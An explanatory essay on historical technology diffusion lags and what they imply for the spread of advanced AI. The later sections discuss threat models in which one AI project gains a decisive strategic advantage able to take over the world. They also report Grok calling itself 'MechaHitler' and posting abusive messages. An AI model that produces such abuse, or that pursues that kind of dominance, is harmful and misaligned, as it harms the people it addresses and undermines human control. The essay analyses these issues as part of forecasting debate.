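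In the cases where a technology arrived quickly, somebody badly wanted it and could use it with what was already there. This was true even of ChatGPT, which depends on an enormous network that had already been built. Local production came quickly where craftsmen had most of the necessary skills, as Japanese smiths and American metalworkers did, and slowly elsewhere.

Technologies nearly always took much longer to come into widespread use than to arrive, and the obstacles were often different. In 1800 vaccine died on ships, but by 1900 the harder problem was getting it to every village. The main exceptions are muskets in Japan, which came into general use within about thirty years, and mobile phones, which did so within about twenty. Seven famous cases cannot establish a trend, so a test of what causes faster diffusion has to rely mostly on the cross-country estimates.

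### When the older technologies arrived

The table uses average adoption lags that Comin and Mestieri estimated for 13 of their 25 technologies. The last column adds each lag to the year of invention.

| Kind | Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag | Implied average arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles | Spindles | 1779 | 119 years | 1898 |
| | Synthetic fibre | 1924 | 38 years | 1962 |
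| Transport | Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 121 years | 1909 |
| | Railway freight | 1825 | 74 years | 1899 |
| | Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 1924 |
| | Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 years | 1931 |
| Steel | Bessemer and open-hearth furnaces | 1855 | 64 years | 1919 |
| | Electric arc furnaces | 1907 | 50 years | 1957 |
| | Oxygen furnaces | 1950 | 14 years | 1964 |
| Communication | Telegraph | 1835 | 45 years | 1880 |
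| | Telephone | 1876 | 50 years | 1926 |
| | Mobile phones | 1973 | 13 years | 1986 |
| | Internet | 1983 | 7 years | 1990 |

Spindles, steamships, railways and the telegraph were invented over a span of 56 years, but their average arrival dates all fall between 1880 and 1909. If most countries could get hardly any foreign technology before the late nineteenth century and nearly all of it afterwards, the lag for spindles, invented in 1779, would be 56 years longer than the lag for the telegraph, invented in 1835, because both would have arrived at about the same time. The actual difference is 74 years. Much of the early fall in lags could therefore reflect a single opening of the world to foreign technology rather than a steady acceleration.

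Some of this clustering may come from the data, since many countries began publishing statistics only in the late nineteenth century and estimated arrival dates often fall close to the first year with data.

Neither the internet nor the growth of trade after 1945 can have caused the fall in average lag from 119 years for spindles to 50 for the telephone, whose average arrival date is 1926. Both could have contributed to later falls. In the full list of 25, the nine technologies from 1885 to 1924 have an average lag of about 42 years, with little sign of a decline among them, and the seven from 1950 onwards average 13. Truncation accounts for part of that drop, and an earlier study of 15 technologies found no change of pace around 1950.

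### Faster ships and telegraphs

Before the telegraph, news of an invention travelled no faster than a person could. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010) describes how quickly this changed between Britain and India.

| Period | Means | Usual time one way |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1830s | Sailing ship round Africa | 4–6 months |
| 1850s | Steamships, with a land crossing in Egypt | 4–6 weeks |
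| 1865 | Land telegraph through the Ottoman Empire | Just over 6 days |
| 1870 | Submarine cable | 6 hours |
| About 1900 | Submarine cable | 1–2 hours |

In the days of sail, a letter-writer waited a year or sometimes two for a reply. The first telegraph lines were slow because operators who knew little English had to relay each message across several borders. One route through Russia and Persia took more than 17 days on average. Telegrams could soon travel much faster. One sent from Karachi in February 1871 reached London in fifty minutes, according to a newspaper item in Papers Past, an online archive from New Zealand.

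The telegraph let merchants order machines and spare parts without waiting months to learn the price. But a twenty-word telegram to India cost almost three pounds in the 1860s, which made it too expensive a way to send instructions for building a steam engine. Skilled people still had to make the journey, and travel sped up much less than messages did. By 1913 the voyage from England to Bombay took 21 days, roughly six to nine times faster than under sail, while messages had become more than a thousand times faster. If a lack of tacit knowledge was what limited diffusion, steamships may have mattered more than telegraph cables because they carried the people who had it.

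The telephone gives reason to doubt that fast news was enough to speed up diffusion. Bell patented it six years after the cable to Bombay opened, yet the telephone's average lag was slightly longer than the telegraph's. Japanese doctors also knew about vaccination for 46 years before they had a vaccine that worked.

In the twentieth century, countries far from the heaviest users of a technology still adopted it more slowly. *The Spatial Diffusion of Technology* (Comin, Dmitriev and Rossi-Hansberg, 2013) found this pattern in data on 20 technologies in 161 countries. For each country, the researchers multiplied its distance from every other country by how much of the technology the other country used, then added up the results. The pattern held after they controlled for income and for any fixed characteristics of each country.

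To explain this, they built a model in which people take up a technology when they meet someone who already has it. Relative to meeting a neighbour, the chance of meeting someone *d* thousand kilometres away is:

$$e^{-\delta d}$$

For the median technology, *δ* is about 1.3, so the chance falls by 73% for every thousand kilometres, to 7% at 2,000 kilometres. The model also predicts that distance should matter less as a technology spreads, because a person needs to learn about it only once and nearby users become common. Among the countries that adopted earliest, the estimated effect of distance weakened over time for 19 of the 20 technologies.

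Comin and colleagues also estimated that meetings were more frequent for newer technologies, as would be expected if communication had improved. But they inferred the frequency of meetings from how fast each technology spread, so the finding partly restates that newer technologies spread faster.

They also found that distance from north to south slowed adoption more than distance from east to west did, which is harder to explain by communication. The paper puts the north-south effect at about forty-seven times the east-west effect, but the coefficients in its table imply only four to six times. Jared Diamond had predicted such a pattern for crops, which need a familiar climate, but the sample contains no crops. Most of the leading countries lie in the same northern latitudes, so distance to the south may partly reflect other differences between rich and poor countries.

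### Written knowledge and schooling

Mokyr (2010), in *The Contribution of Economic History to the Study of Innovation*, proposes that lower "access costs", the costs of finding out what somebody else already knows, helped technology spread faster well before the telegraph. Printing lowered these costs, and so did eighteenth-century scientists' habit of publishing their results in return for credit. Before then, people could brew beer without knowing about yeast, but they struggled to adapt a technique to new conditions because they didn't know why it worked. Written explanations helped people elsewhere adjust a method to their own materials and needs.

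This explanation starts early enough to account for faster diffusion, but nobody has measured access costs, so we cannot check whether they fell at the same pace as adoption lags. The best test is Meiji Japan. Juhász and colleagues found that the industries there with the most to learn from Britain grew faster than others only after translators had put technical knowledge into Japanese.

People also need enough schooling to use what is written down. The broadest evidence comes from *Cross-Country Technology Adoption* (Comin and Hobijn, 2003), which compares the use of 25 technologies in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001. Comin and Hobijn measured how far each country was above or below the average for the same technology at the same time, then looked for traits that leading countries shared. This method can explain why one country was ahead of another but, as they acknowledge, not why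 the average rose, because it removes the average.

Before 1970, an extra three percentage points of secondary enrolment was associated with about 1% more use of a technology, after allowing for income. The link was strongest for electricity, broadcasting, newspapers and personal computers, and weak or negative for textiles, steel and shipping. Secondary enrolment after 1970 had no clear link with use, perhaps because new technologies such as computers required a university education.

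Studies of individual workers also suggest that schooling helps with some technologies and not others. In one described by Comin and Mestieri, Riddell and Song used changes in Canada's compulsory schooling laws to separate the effect of education from that of ability. Finishing high school raised a worker's chance of using a computer at work by 37 percentage points but had no significant effect on the chance of using a computer-controlled machine. The schooling of the technicians who installed those machines may have mattered more.

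Schooling probably has more effect on how many people use a technology than on when it first arrives. A few trained people can run a country's first mill or telephone exchange, and the owners can hire them from abroad, as Bombay's mill owners did. Schooling is therefore more likely to explain the faster spread of technology within countries than the fall in adoption lags.

### Richer customers and larger markets

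Companies have to recover the cost of a factory or network from sales, so richer or larger markets attract them sooner. In Comin and Hobijn's data, a country with 1% higher income per person used about 1% more of a typical technology, and income alone accounted for roughly 24% of the differences between countries. Rising purchasing power also helped speed the uptake of the household goods that Van den Bulte studied in the United States.

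Demand can change the speed of diffusion within a few years. In work that Comin and Mestieri summarise, Comin followed 22 manufacturing processes in Britain after the Second World War and found that firms adopted them faster when the economy was growing strongly. Eight years after numerically controlled lathes came to Britain, for example, only 7% of potential users had them. A model that ignored the state of the economy predicted more than 30%, but the prediction fell to 13% once Comin allowed for the weak economy of those years.

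Rising income is consistent with the timing of faster diffusion in rich countries, where incomes have grown since the early nineteenth century. It fits the rest of the world less well, because adoption lags fell faster in poorer countries than in rich ones even as poorer countries' incomes fell further behind. A few wealthy customers in one city may be enough to bring in a technology, so average income could have little effect on when it arrives but a large effect on how many people then use it.

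### Trade, empire and government

Of these causes, trade and empire best fit the cluster of arrival dates around 1900. Steamships, telegraphs and colonial governments reached many places within a few decades of one another, and each helped bring in the others. The Marquess of Dalhousie, who governed India from 1848 to 1856, wanted a telegraph network of 10,000 kilometres, and construction of the main lines began in 1853. The network helped the British crush the uprising of 1857, after which they hurried to extend it, and by 1865 it was 28,000 kilometres long. By 1895 India had more kilometres of railway than Britain.

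Colonial rule did less for local production, and a country could catch up without being colonized. Japan, which was never a colony, went further than India in learning to make the machines it used. Multinational companies have since taken over some of the transfer of equipment and staff, as Vodafone did with M-Pesa in Kenya, but the cross-country studies do not measure their effect.

The measured effect of trade on the spread of technology is small. In Comin and Hobijn's sample, a country that was 12 to 15% more open to trade was about 1% ahead in technology, and even this lead disappeared when they allowed for how much electricity each country produced. Trading with more advanced partners did not help. Openness mattered mainly for technologies that replaced an earlier one, such as lorries, which took freight from railways. Comin and Hobijn suggest that owners of the older technology lobby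 to keep the new one out, and that foreign competition reduces what they gain from lobbying.

Comin and Hobijn's results for government fit the same explanation, though somewhat awkwardly. Military regimes used less new technology, perhaps because investors feared that soldiers would seize their property. But countries with effective legislatures also used less. Comin and Hobijn suspect that lobbyists could get these legislatures to pass laws protecting old industries. The sample includes only countries that became rich, so it is weak evidence about countries with much worse governments.

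Catching up among these 23 countries became faster after the Second World War. The gap between leaders and followers closed by about 10% a year before 1945 and by 13.7% afterwards, so it halved in about five years instead of seven. Comin and Hobijn think this happened because the countries had grown more alike in schooling, openness and government. This conjecture is plausible, but it concerns a gap among rich countries and does little to explain the much larger fall in lags elsewhere.

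### Networks already in place

A new technology can spread quickly if it runs on something people already have. WIPO contrasts language models, which use the existing internet, with electric cars, which need charging stations. Each layer of digital technology has made the next one easier to add, so the latest layer has spread quickly partly because of infrastructure built over earlier decades.

Comin and Hobijn also found, over a longer period, that countries that had used one technology heavily generally used more of its successor. Steel was an exception, as heavy users of older furnaces were slower to adopt new ones. The overall pattern is evidence against the idea that countries usually gain by skipping a stage, although mobile phones in India and Nigeria show that it can happen.

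Losing old equipment does not necessarily speed the adoption of newer technology. West German steel output was 86% lower in 1946 than in 1938, compared with a fall of 36% in the rest of Europe. Output grew by 375% over the next fifteen years, but West Germany relied more than its neighbours on the Bessemer process, which dates from the 1850s. This suggests that existing furnaces were not the only obstacle to newer ones, presumably because skills and suppliers had survived the bombing better than the furnaces had.

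Existing networks help explain why digital technologies arrive so fast, but not why lags fell in the nineteenth century. The telegraph was useless without a whole network, whereas an owner could install spindles in a single mill. Yet the telegraph arrived more than twice as fast as spindles, according to the estimates above.

### A change in the kind of technology

The average lag can also fall without any given kind of technology spreading faster. Economists call this a composition effect. Suppose that heavy equipment always takes *D*<sub>H</sub> years to arrive and cheap devices or software always take *D*<sub>L</sub>. If heavy equipment makes up a share *h* of new technologies, the average lag is:

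$$\bar{D} = h\,D_H + (1-h)\,D_L$$

If heavy technologies have a lag of 50 years and others have a lag of 10, the average lag is 46 years when nine in ten new technologies are heavy and 22 years when three in ten are. The average falls by more than half, even though a country still waits 50 years for a heavy technology such as a power station or a steelworks.

This is plausible because the older technologies in the studies include ships and railways, while the newer ones include mobile phones and the internet. Comin and Hobijn later found that lags differ more between technologies than between countries. That finding is consistent with a composition effect but does not prove one, because the technologies also come from different dates, and a steady speeding-up of all technologies would also produce large differences between old and new ones.

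How widely a technology is used also depends on the country. In their 2006 study of about 115 technologies, Comin and colleagues found that much the same countries ranked highest in the use of nearly every one. Countries were less consistent in how fast their use grew. In the study of distance, their rankings by growth in use had a correlation of only about 0.2 from one technology to the next. Australia, for example, was slow to expand air freight but quick to build railways.

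Comparing technologies of the same kind removes much of the composition effect. Lags fell within all four groups in the table above, although the telephone took slightly longer than the telegraph. Steel is the most useful group because steelworks have always been heavy and expensive. Its average lag fell from 64 years for Bessemer and open-hearth furnaces to 50 for electric arc furnaces and 14 for oxygen furnaces, about the same as for mobile phones.

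Even steel is an imperfect test, because an oxygen furnace works much like Bessemer's but uses pure oxygen instead of air, so steelmakers already understood most of it. Only 39 countries have usable estimates, and truncation has probably shortened the average lag. Solar power and electric cars took much longer to arrive than mobile phones did, which suggests that large physical systems can still be slow. Too few of the recent technologies are heavy to show how much of the fall in lags comes from the shift to lighter ones.

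## What the record implies for the spread of advanced AI

Most people who forecast AI's effects from the history of technology expect them to take decades. Their critics reply that people had to install and learn earlier technologies, while capable AI could do much of that work itself. History fits the slower forecast well for AI as most firms use it now, but it is a weaker guide to more capable systems because no earlier technology could help with its own adoption. Whether the country or company with the best AI would stay ahead is a separate question, and even a lag of a few months could leave rivals far behind.

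### The case for decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known version of the view that AI will spread slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can keep AI under control as a tool, and that its largest economic effects will take decades. They still consider AI important, and put it in the same category as electricity and the internet.

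Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early adopters try the products, for example by building simple apps. Eventually, people adapt their habits and organisations to what the technology can do. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster research does not remove the later delays.

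Safety is one source of delay. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these uses relied on statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, an American maker of hospital software, did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was little help when the doctor had not yet noticed the infection.

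Safety also limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they could not be allowed to learn by crashing. In other areas, learning is harder because much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit. An AI product may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each firm, and privacy rules limit how much firms can share.

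*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, adds that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it feels much faster because people have to decide about each new capability as soon as they hear of it. By contrast, internet users in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while prices fell.

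Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, drew a similar conclusion from the steam engine. In *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), he imagines someone who saw Newcomen's engine in 1712 and predicted that engines would replace horses. The prediction would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Steam engines were too heavy for most fields, so farmers had to wait for the internal combustion engine. Railways increased the number of horses for a while, because people needed them to carry goods to and from the stations.

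Crawford expects AI to raise economic growth a great deal, possibly to more than 10% a year, and guesses that the transition will take decades. That is slower than many AI researchers expect, but faster than the spread of farming, which he says took thousands of years, or industry, which took centuries. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly estimates that a technology takes about a human lifetime to reshape the world economy.

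In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain the most power by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, not, as is commonly thought, by dominating the most advanced new industries. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools in more industries. Japan's success in electronics in the 1980s did not let it overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

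Applied to AI, this suggests that having many people who can adapt existing models may matter more than having the best model. But Ding has only a few cases, and the countries that rose differed from their rivals in much more than their supply of engineers.

### Who does the work of adoption

All these arguments assume that people and institutions set the pace. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that adoption would take *T*₀ years if people did all the work, including designing products, retraining staff and getting approvals. AI can do some of this work *s* times as fast, but a share *f* still has to proceed at human speed. If the tasks follow one another, adoption will take:

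$$T = T_0\left(f + \frac{1-f}{s}\right)$$

Suppose *T*₀ is 40 years, roughly the time American factories took to electrify, and AI works ten times as fast as people (*s* = 10). Adoption then takes 22 years if half the work has to proceed at human speed, but less than 8 years if only a tenth does. Raising *s* to 1,000 shortens the first time only to 20 years and the second to 4.

These numbers are invented, but they show how two people could agree about what AI can do and still disagree by decades about when its effects will come. Narayanan and Kapoor think *f* is large and, where mistakes are dangerous, should stay large. They therefore say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument.

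Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a further assumption in their essay, that AI can get better at real work only by learning from real use. If so, each round of progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. This need not hold for every skill. A system that became extremely good at programming might learn to plan and organise well enough to advance quickly in other kinds of work, without much feedback from them.

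### The case that AI is different

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It argues that the boldest users set the speed of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital had to buy a sepsis predictor, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas doctors could start using ChatGPT without asking the hospital. Because AI can answer questions much as a junior colleague would, people can fit it into their work without rebuilding anything.

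The group also doubts that people are as cautious as the slow view assumes. After an update in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abusive messages for hours. Its owners briefly took it down, and people then went back to asking it questions.

The two sides cite very different evidence about doctors. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two surveys must have asked different doctors or different questions. A rise of one percentage point in a year is slow, but it predates the most capable models.

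The AI Futures Project also thinks hours of use are a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official might make a major decision after a single conversation with a chatbot. This is a fair objection to judging AI by the small share of work hours that involve it, but such limited use would have to bring very large gains to raise total output much.

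The adopters that matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few regulations and know how to use their own models. If those models speed up AI research, capabilities could rise quickly even while most of the economy changes slowly. In 2025 the group expected such a feedback loop to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as laws or the need for experiments on people. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself this way.

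Their essay explicitly leaves out military AI. This is a serious gap, because war spread muskets quickly through Japan, and similar rivalry could push normally cautious institutions to adopt AI before they have tested it properly.

The two sides also disagree about why AI learns some skills slowly. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. On this view, two decades have been spent on self-driving cars because those systems learned inefficiently, and future systems may learn more efficiently. But teenagers already have sixteen years' experience of the physical world, so the comparison exaggerates how quickly people learn to drive.

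### AI as a skilled migrant

One of Crawford's readers suggested comparing advanced AI to an educated immigrant instead of a machine, because an enterprising newcomer can find useful work within months, while an economy may need decades to absorb a new technology. The reader did not think any AI in 2024 could do this. Another reader objected that most immigrants start in odd jobs and very few run an important department soon after they arrive.

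Printing and cotton spinning spread with skilled migrants, who were few and took years to train. If an AI model had such skills, its owner could copy it to another city in minutes, although each copy would need chips and electricity to run. That would largely remove one of the oldest causes of slow diffusion, the shortage of skilled workers.

Some obstacles to adoption might remain even with advanced AI. Bombay's cotton mills imported British machines and managers, but this did not settle how many machines each worker would look after. Similarly, an AI adviser could probably design a better way to run a hospital or a ministry, but the staff and the voters would still have to accept it.

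Replacing workers with AI can be much faster than using it to help them, as Gwern, a writer on AI, argued in reply to Crawford. Gwern had been asking artists about decorative capital letters for his website. When image generators became good enough, he stopped looking for an artist the same night. Nobody had to retrain an artist or reorganise a studio. This works best when the buyer wants a self-contained product. A nurse or a bank manager does many tasks that no job description lists, so an employer would have to identify and reassign those tasks before replacing either one.

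Conffab's *Horses* (2025) excerpts an essay that uses Crawford's main example to argue against him. It argues that engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries and had no effect on horses for most of that time, but that 90% of the horses in the United States then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The 90% figure seems too high, since American farms had about 19 million horses and mules in 1930 and nearly 8 million in 1950, a fall of about 60%. Still, that is a rapid decline after a long period of gradual improvement in engines.

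Gradual progress can cause sudden replacement because an owner switches when the machine becomes cheaper than what it replaces, as in the earlier example of engines and horses at a mine. Most owners switch at about the same time if their costs are similar, but the change takes decades if costs differ widely, as they did between places with cheap and expensive coal. AI could therefore replace people quickly in work that is much the same everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that translators and copywriters have already lost a substantial number of jobs, though they consider these occupations exceptions.

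### What happened by mid-2026

By 2026, AI had begun to do more of the technical work of adoption. In May, Google announced that a team of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own, had built a computer operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Simple operating systems are also common student projects, so the agents might have copied existing work. But the researchers accepted that the project added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

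If so, writing software may soon cause little of the delay, and deciding exactly what the software should do may cause more. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction in 2025, that people would spend more of their time specifying tasks and overseeing AI. Adoption would still be much faster in firms whose main obstacle had been a shortage of programmers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025 but that the use of agents was still at an early stage, so we can learn little from that year's figures about how fast agents will spread.

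In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson largely sided with the view that AI would change the economy slowly. He noted that American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. He was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thought they might justify extraordinary government restrictions on AI companies.

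In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan opposed most such restrictions. They preferred to strengthen defences across society, partly because rival states can match the best models within months. But they agreed that an attacker does not need to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology, so even on their view, harmful uses could spread quickly while the economy changes slowly.

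### How a short lag can leave a large gap

A few months sounds negligible beside the adoption lags of the nineteenth century. But how far behind a follower is depends on how much the leader improves during the lag. If the leader's technology improves at a continuous rate *g* and the follower is *L* years behind on the same path, the leader's advantage is:

$$\text{gap} = e^{gL}$$

The growth rates and lags in the table are illustrative, not measurements.

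| Follower's lag | Rate of improvement | Leader's level relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% a year | 1.6 times |
| 50 years | 2% a year | 2.7 times |
| 6 months | Doubling every year | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | Doubling every four months | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | Doubling every four months | 1.7 times |

The fall in adoption lags over two centuries does not guarantee that followers are closer to the leaders in what they can do, because the gap also depends on how fast the technology improves. If a technology improves by 1% a year, the leader's version is about 1.6 times as good as that of a country fifty years behind. If it doubles every four months, the leader's version is about 2.8 times as good as that of a company six months behind, and the company would have to cut its lag to less than three months to bring that ratio down to about 1.6.

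The effect of a 2.8-fold gap depends on what is doubling. If it is the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap does not make the leading country's model 2.8 times as useful, let alone the country 2.8 times as rich, because few customers pay extra for ability they don't need.

A follower may also have an older model than the leader, but it can make up for this by using AI more. Suppose the leader's model makes people 50% more productive at the tasks they use it for, but they use it for only a tenth of their work. Output rises by about 5%. If a follower's model raises productivity by 25% and people use it for four-tenths of their work, output rises by about 10%. This example illustrates Ding's argument, which fails only if the best model can do something decisive that no amount of older AI can match.

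### Whether a leader could stay ahead

Writers on AI call that possibility a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one group to take over the world if it chose to. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that one group could gain such a lead even if AI improves gradually. A common view holds that this would require a sudden leap, because gradual progress would keep several rivals close together. Kokotajlo assumed, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Under that assumption, he put the chance of a single project gaining such a lead at 30% or more.

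Kokotajlo began with war, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead should have the same effect, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should. In the formula above, multiplying *g* by ten and dividing *L* by ten leaves the gap unchanged.

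He then argued that an AI company could keep a lead that long. It could use everyone else's published research and keep its own secret. Leaks would not become ten times more common, because spies and disloyal employees would still work at human speed. Britain had failed to keep its textile machinery to itself, but he thought a whole economy leaked far more than one company would. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

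The historical evidence is the weakest part of this argument. Conquest depends on supplies and politics as well as weapons. The United States had far more advanced weapons than the Taliban and still failed to keep them out of power in Afghanistan. Kokotajlo's figure of a 30-year lead is also based on great powers, which already controlled a large part of the world's resources. A company would start much smaller, so it would presumably need a longer lead. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

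A company that keeps its discoveries secret may also have to forgo selling them, while competitors that do sell can spend the income on research. Kokotajlo replied that DeepMind, now part of Google, had lost money for years while its parent company covered its losses. Such losses are harder to sustain when the best models cost billions of dollars to train. But a company can sell access to a model without revealing how it works, as the leading American companies do.

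Kokotajlo himself found a more basic mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 300 secret discoveries and its rival gains 100 a year, the rival is three years behind. If progress speeds up and the rival gains 1,000 a year, the same 300 discoveries give a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

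He compared the two projects to identical cars joining a motorway. If both speed up in the same way, the distance between them grows but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind pushing both cars. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the leader gains a little in distance but loses most of its lead in time. He concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought a decisive lead was possible if one company did, say, 30% of the important research.

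When a reader asked whether power might depend on the number of secret discoveries rather than on time, Kokotajlo replied that it might, in which case his correction would matter less. The correction is still an important caveat to the formula, because faster progress widens the gap only if the follower's lag does not shrink in proportion, and public research tends to shrink it.

A later report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, examines income instead of conquest. It simulates a leader and a follower that compete in AI capability, in using AI across the economy and in computing infrastructure. The leader could pull away if better AI sped up AI research, or if wider use produced data that improved its models. Even if the follower's models were nearly as good, the leader could also pull away by spending its AI income on more chips, which would lead to better models and more income.

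Of 4,000 model runs, each with a different combination of assumptions, between 40 and 60% ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's and the gap still growing, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment could adjust. That gap would be far larger than the one that has opened between Western and other incomes since 1820. In 96% of these cases AI was speeding up AI research, and the median time to reach the threshold by that route was about ten years. Only 82 runs, about 2% of the total, reached it without AI speeding up AI research, nearly all of them through investment in chips.

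These percentages depend on which assumptions the author varied and by how much, so they are not probabilities. The author presents them as a way to study how such competition works, not as forecasts. The model also has only two blocs. In the past, followers often learned from third countries or hired people from them, so leaving those countries out probably makes it too easy for a leader to stay ahead.

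The results on timing are more useful. Slowing the leader's research and restricting its computing supply prevented permanent dominance in more than 90% of the cases driven by investment, even if the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own. The same measures worked in only 12% of the cases where AI was speeding up AI research. Weak early measures did better than strong late ones, but a government acting early would not yet know which kind of race it was in.

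### Observations that would favour each view

Slow growth in AI use so far fits the slow view's prediction, but it does not refute the other view, because AI may still be in the slow early part of its S-curve. The table lists evidence that would better distinguish between the two views.

| What to observe | Favours change over decades | Favours a break with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working time that involves AI | Grows mainly because more people try it | Rises sharply among people who already use it |
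| Human work needed to install AI in a firm | Stays high even as models improve | Falls steeply with each new generation |
| Use in hospitals, courts and other high-risk settings | Waits years for testing and approval | Follows new capabilities within months |
| Employment in exposed occupations | Tasks change but most jobs remain | Falls quickly once models pass some level of ability |
| AI research | Stays on its earlier trend although AI does more of the work | Speeds up markedly, and the gains carry over to other fields |

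The human work of installing AI is probably the most informative of these, because it bears directly on the premise that people set the pace. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI was still sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere in 2025 to help them use its models. If agents took over most of that work and customers were ready just as quickly, *f* in the adoption formula would be smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor think. If the agents finished in a day but the customer then spent two years on approvals and retraining, Narayanan and Kapoor would be largely right.

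Other evidence bears on whether a leader will stay ahead. If progress speeds up while open-weight models stay the same number of months behind the best closed ones, the gap in ability is growing. Kokotajlo's original view would also gain support if leading companies stopped selling their best models and made a growing share of discoveries in secret. A widening gap in income and computing power between countries with about equally good models would instead be evidence for the hardware route in *Decisive Economic Advantage*.
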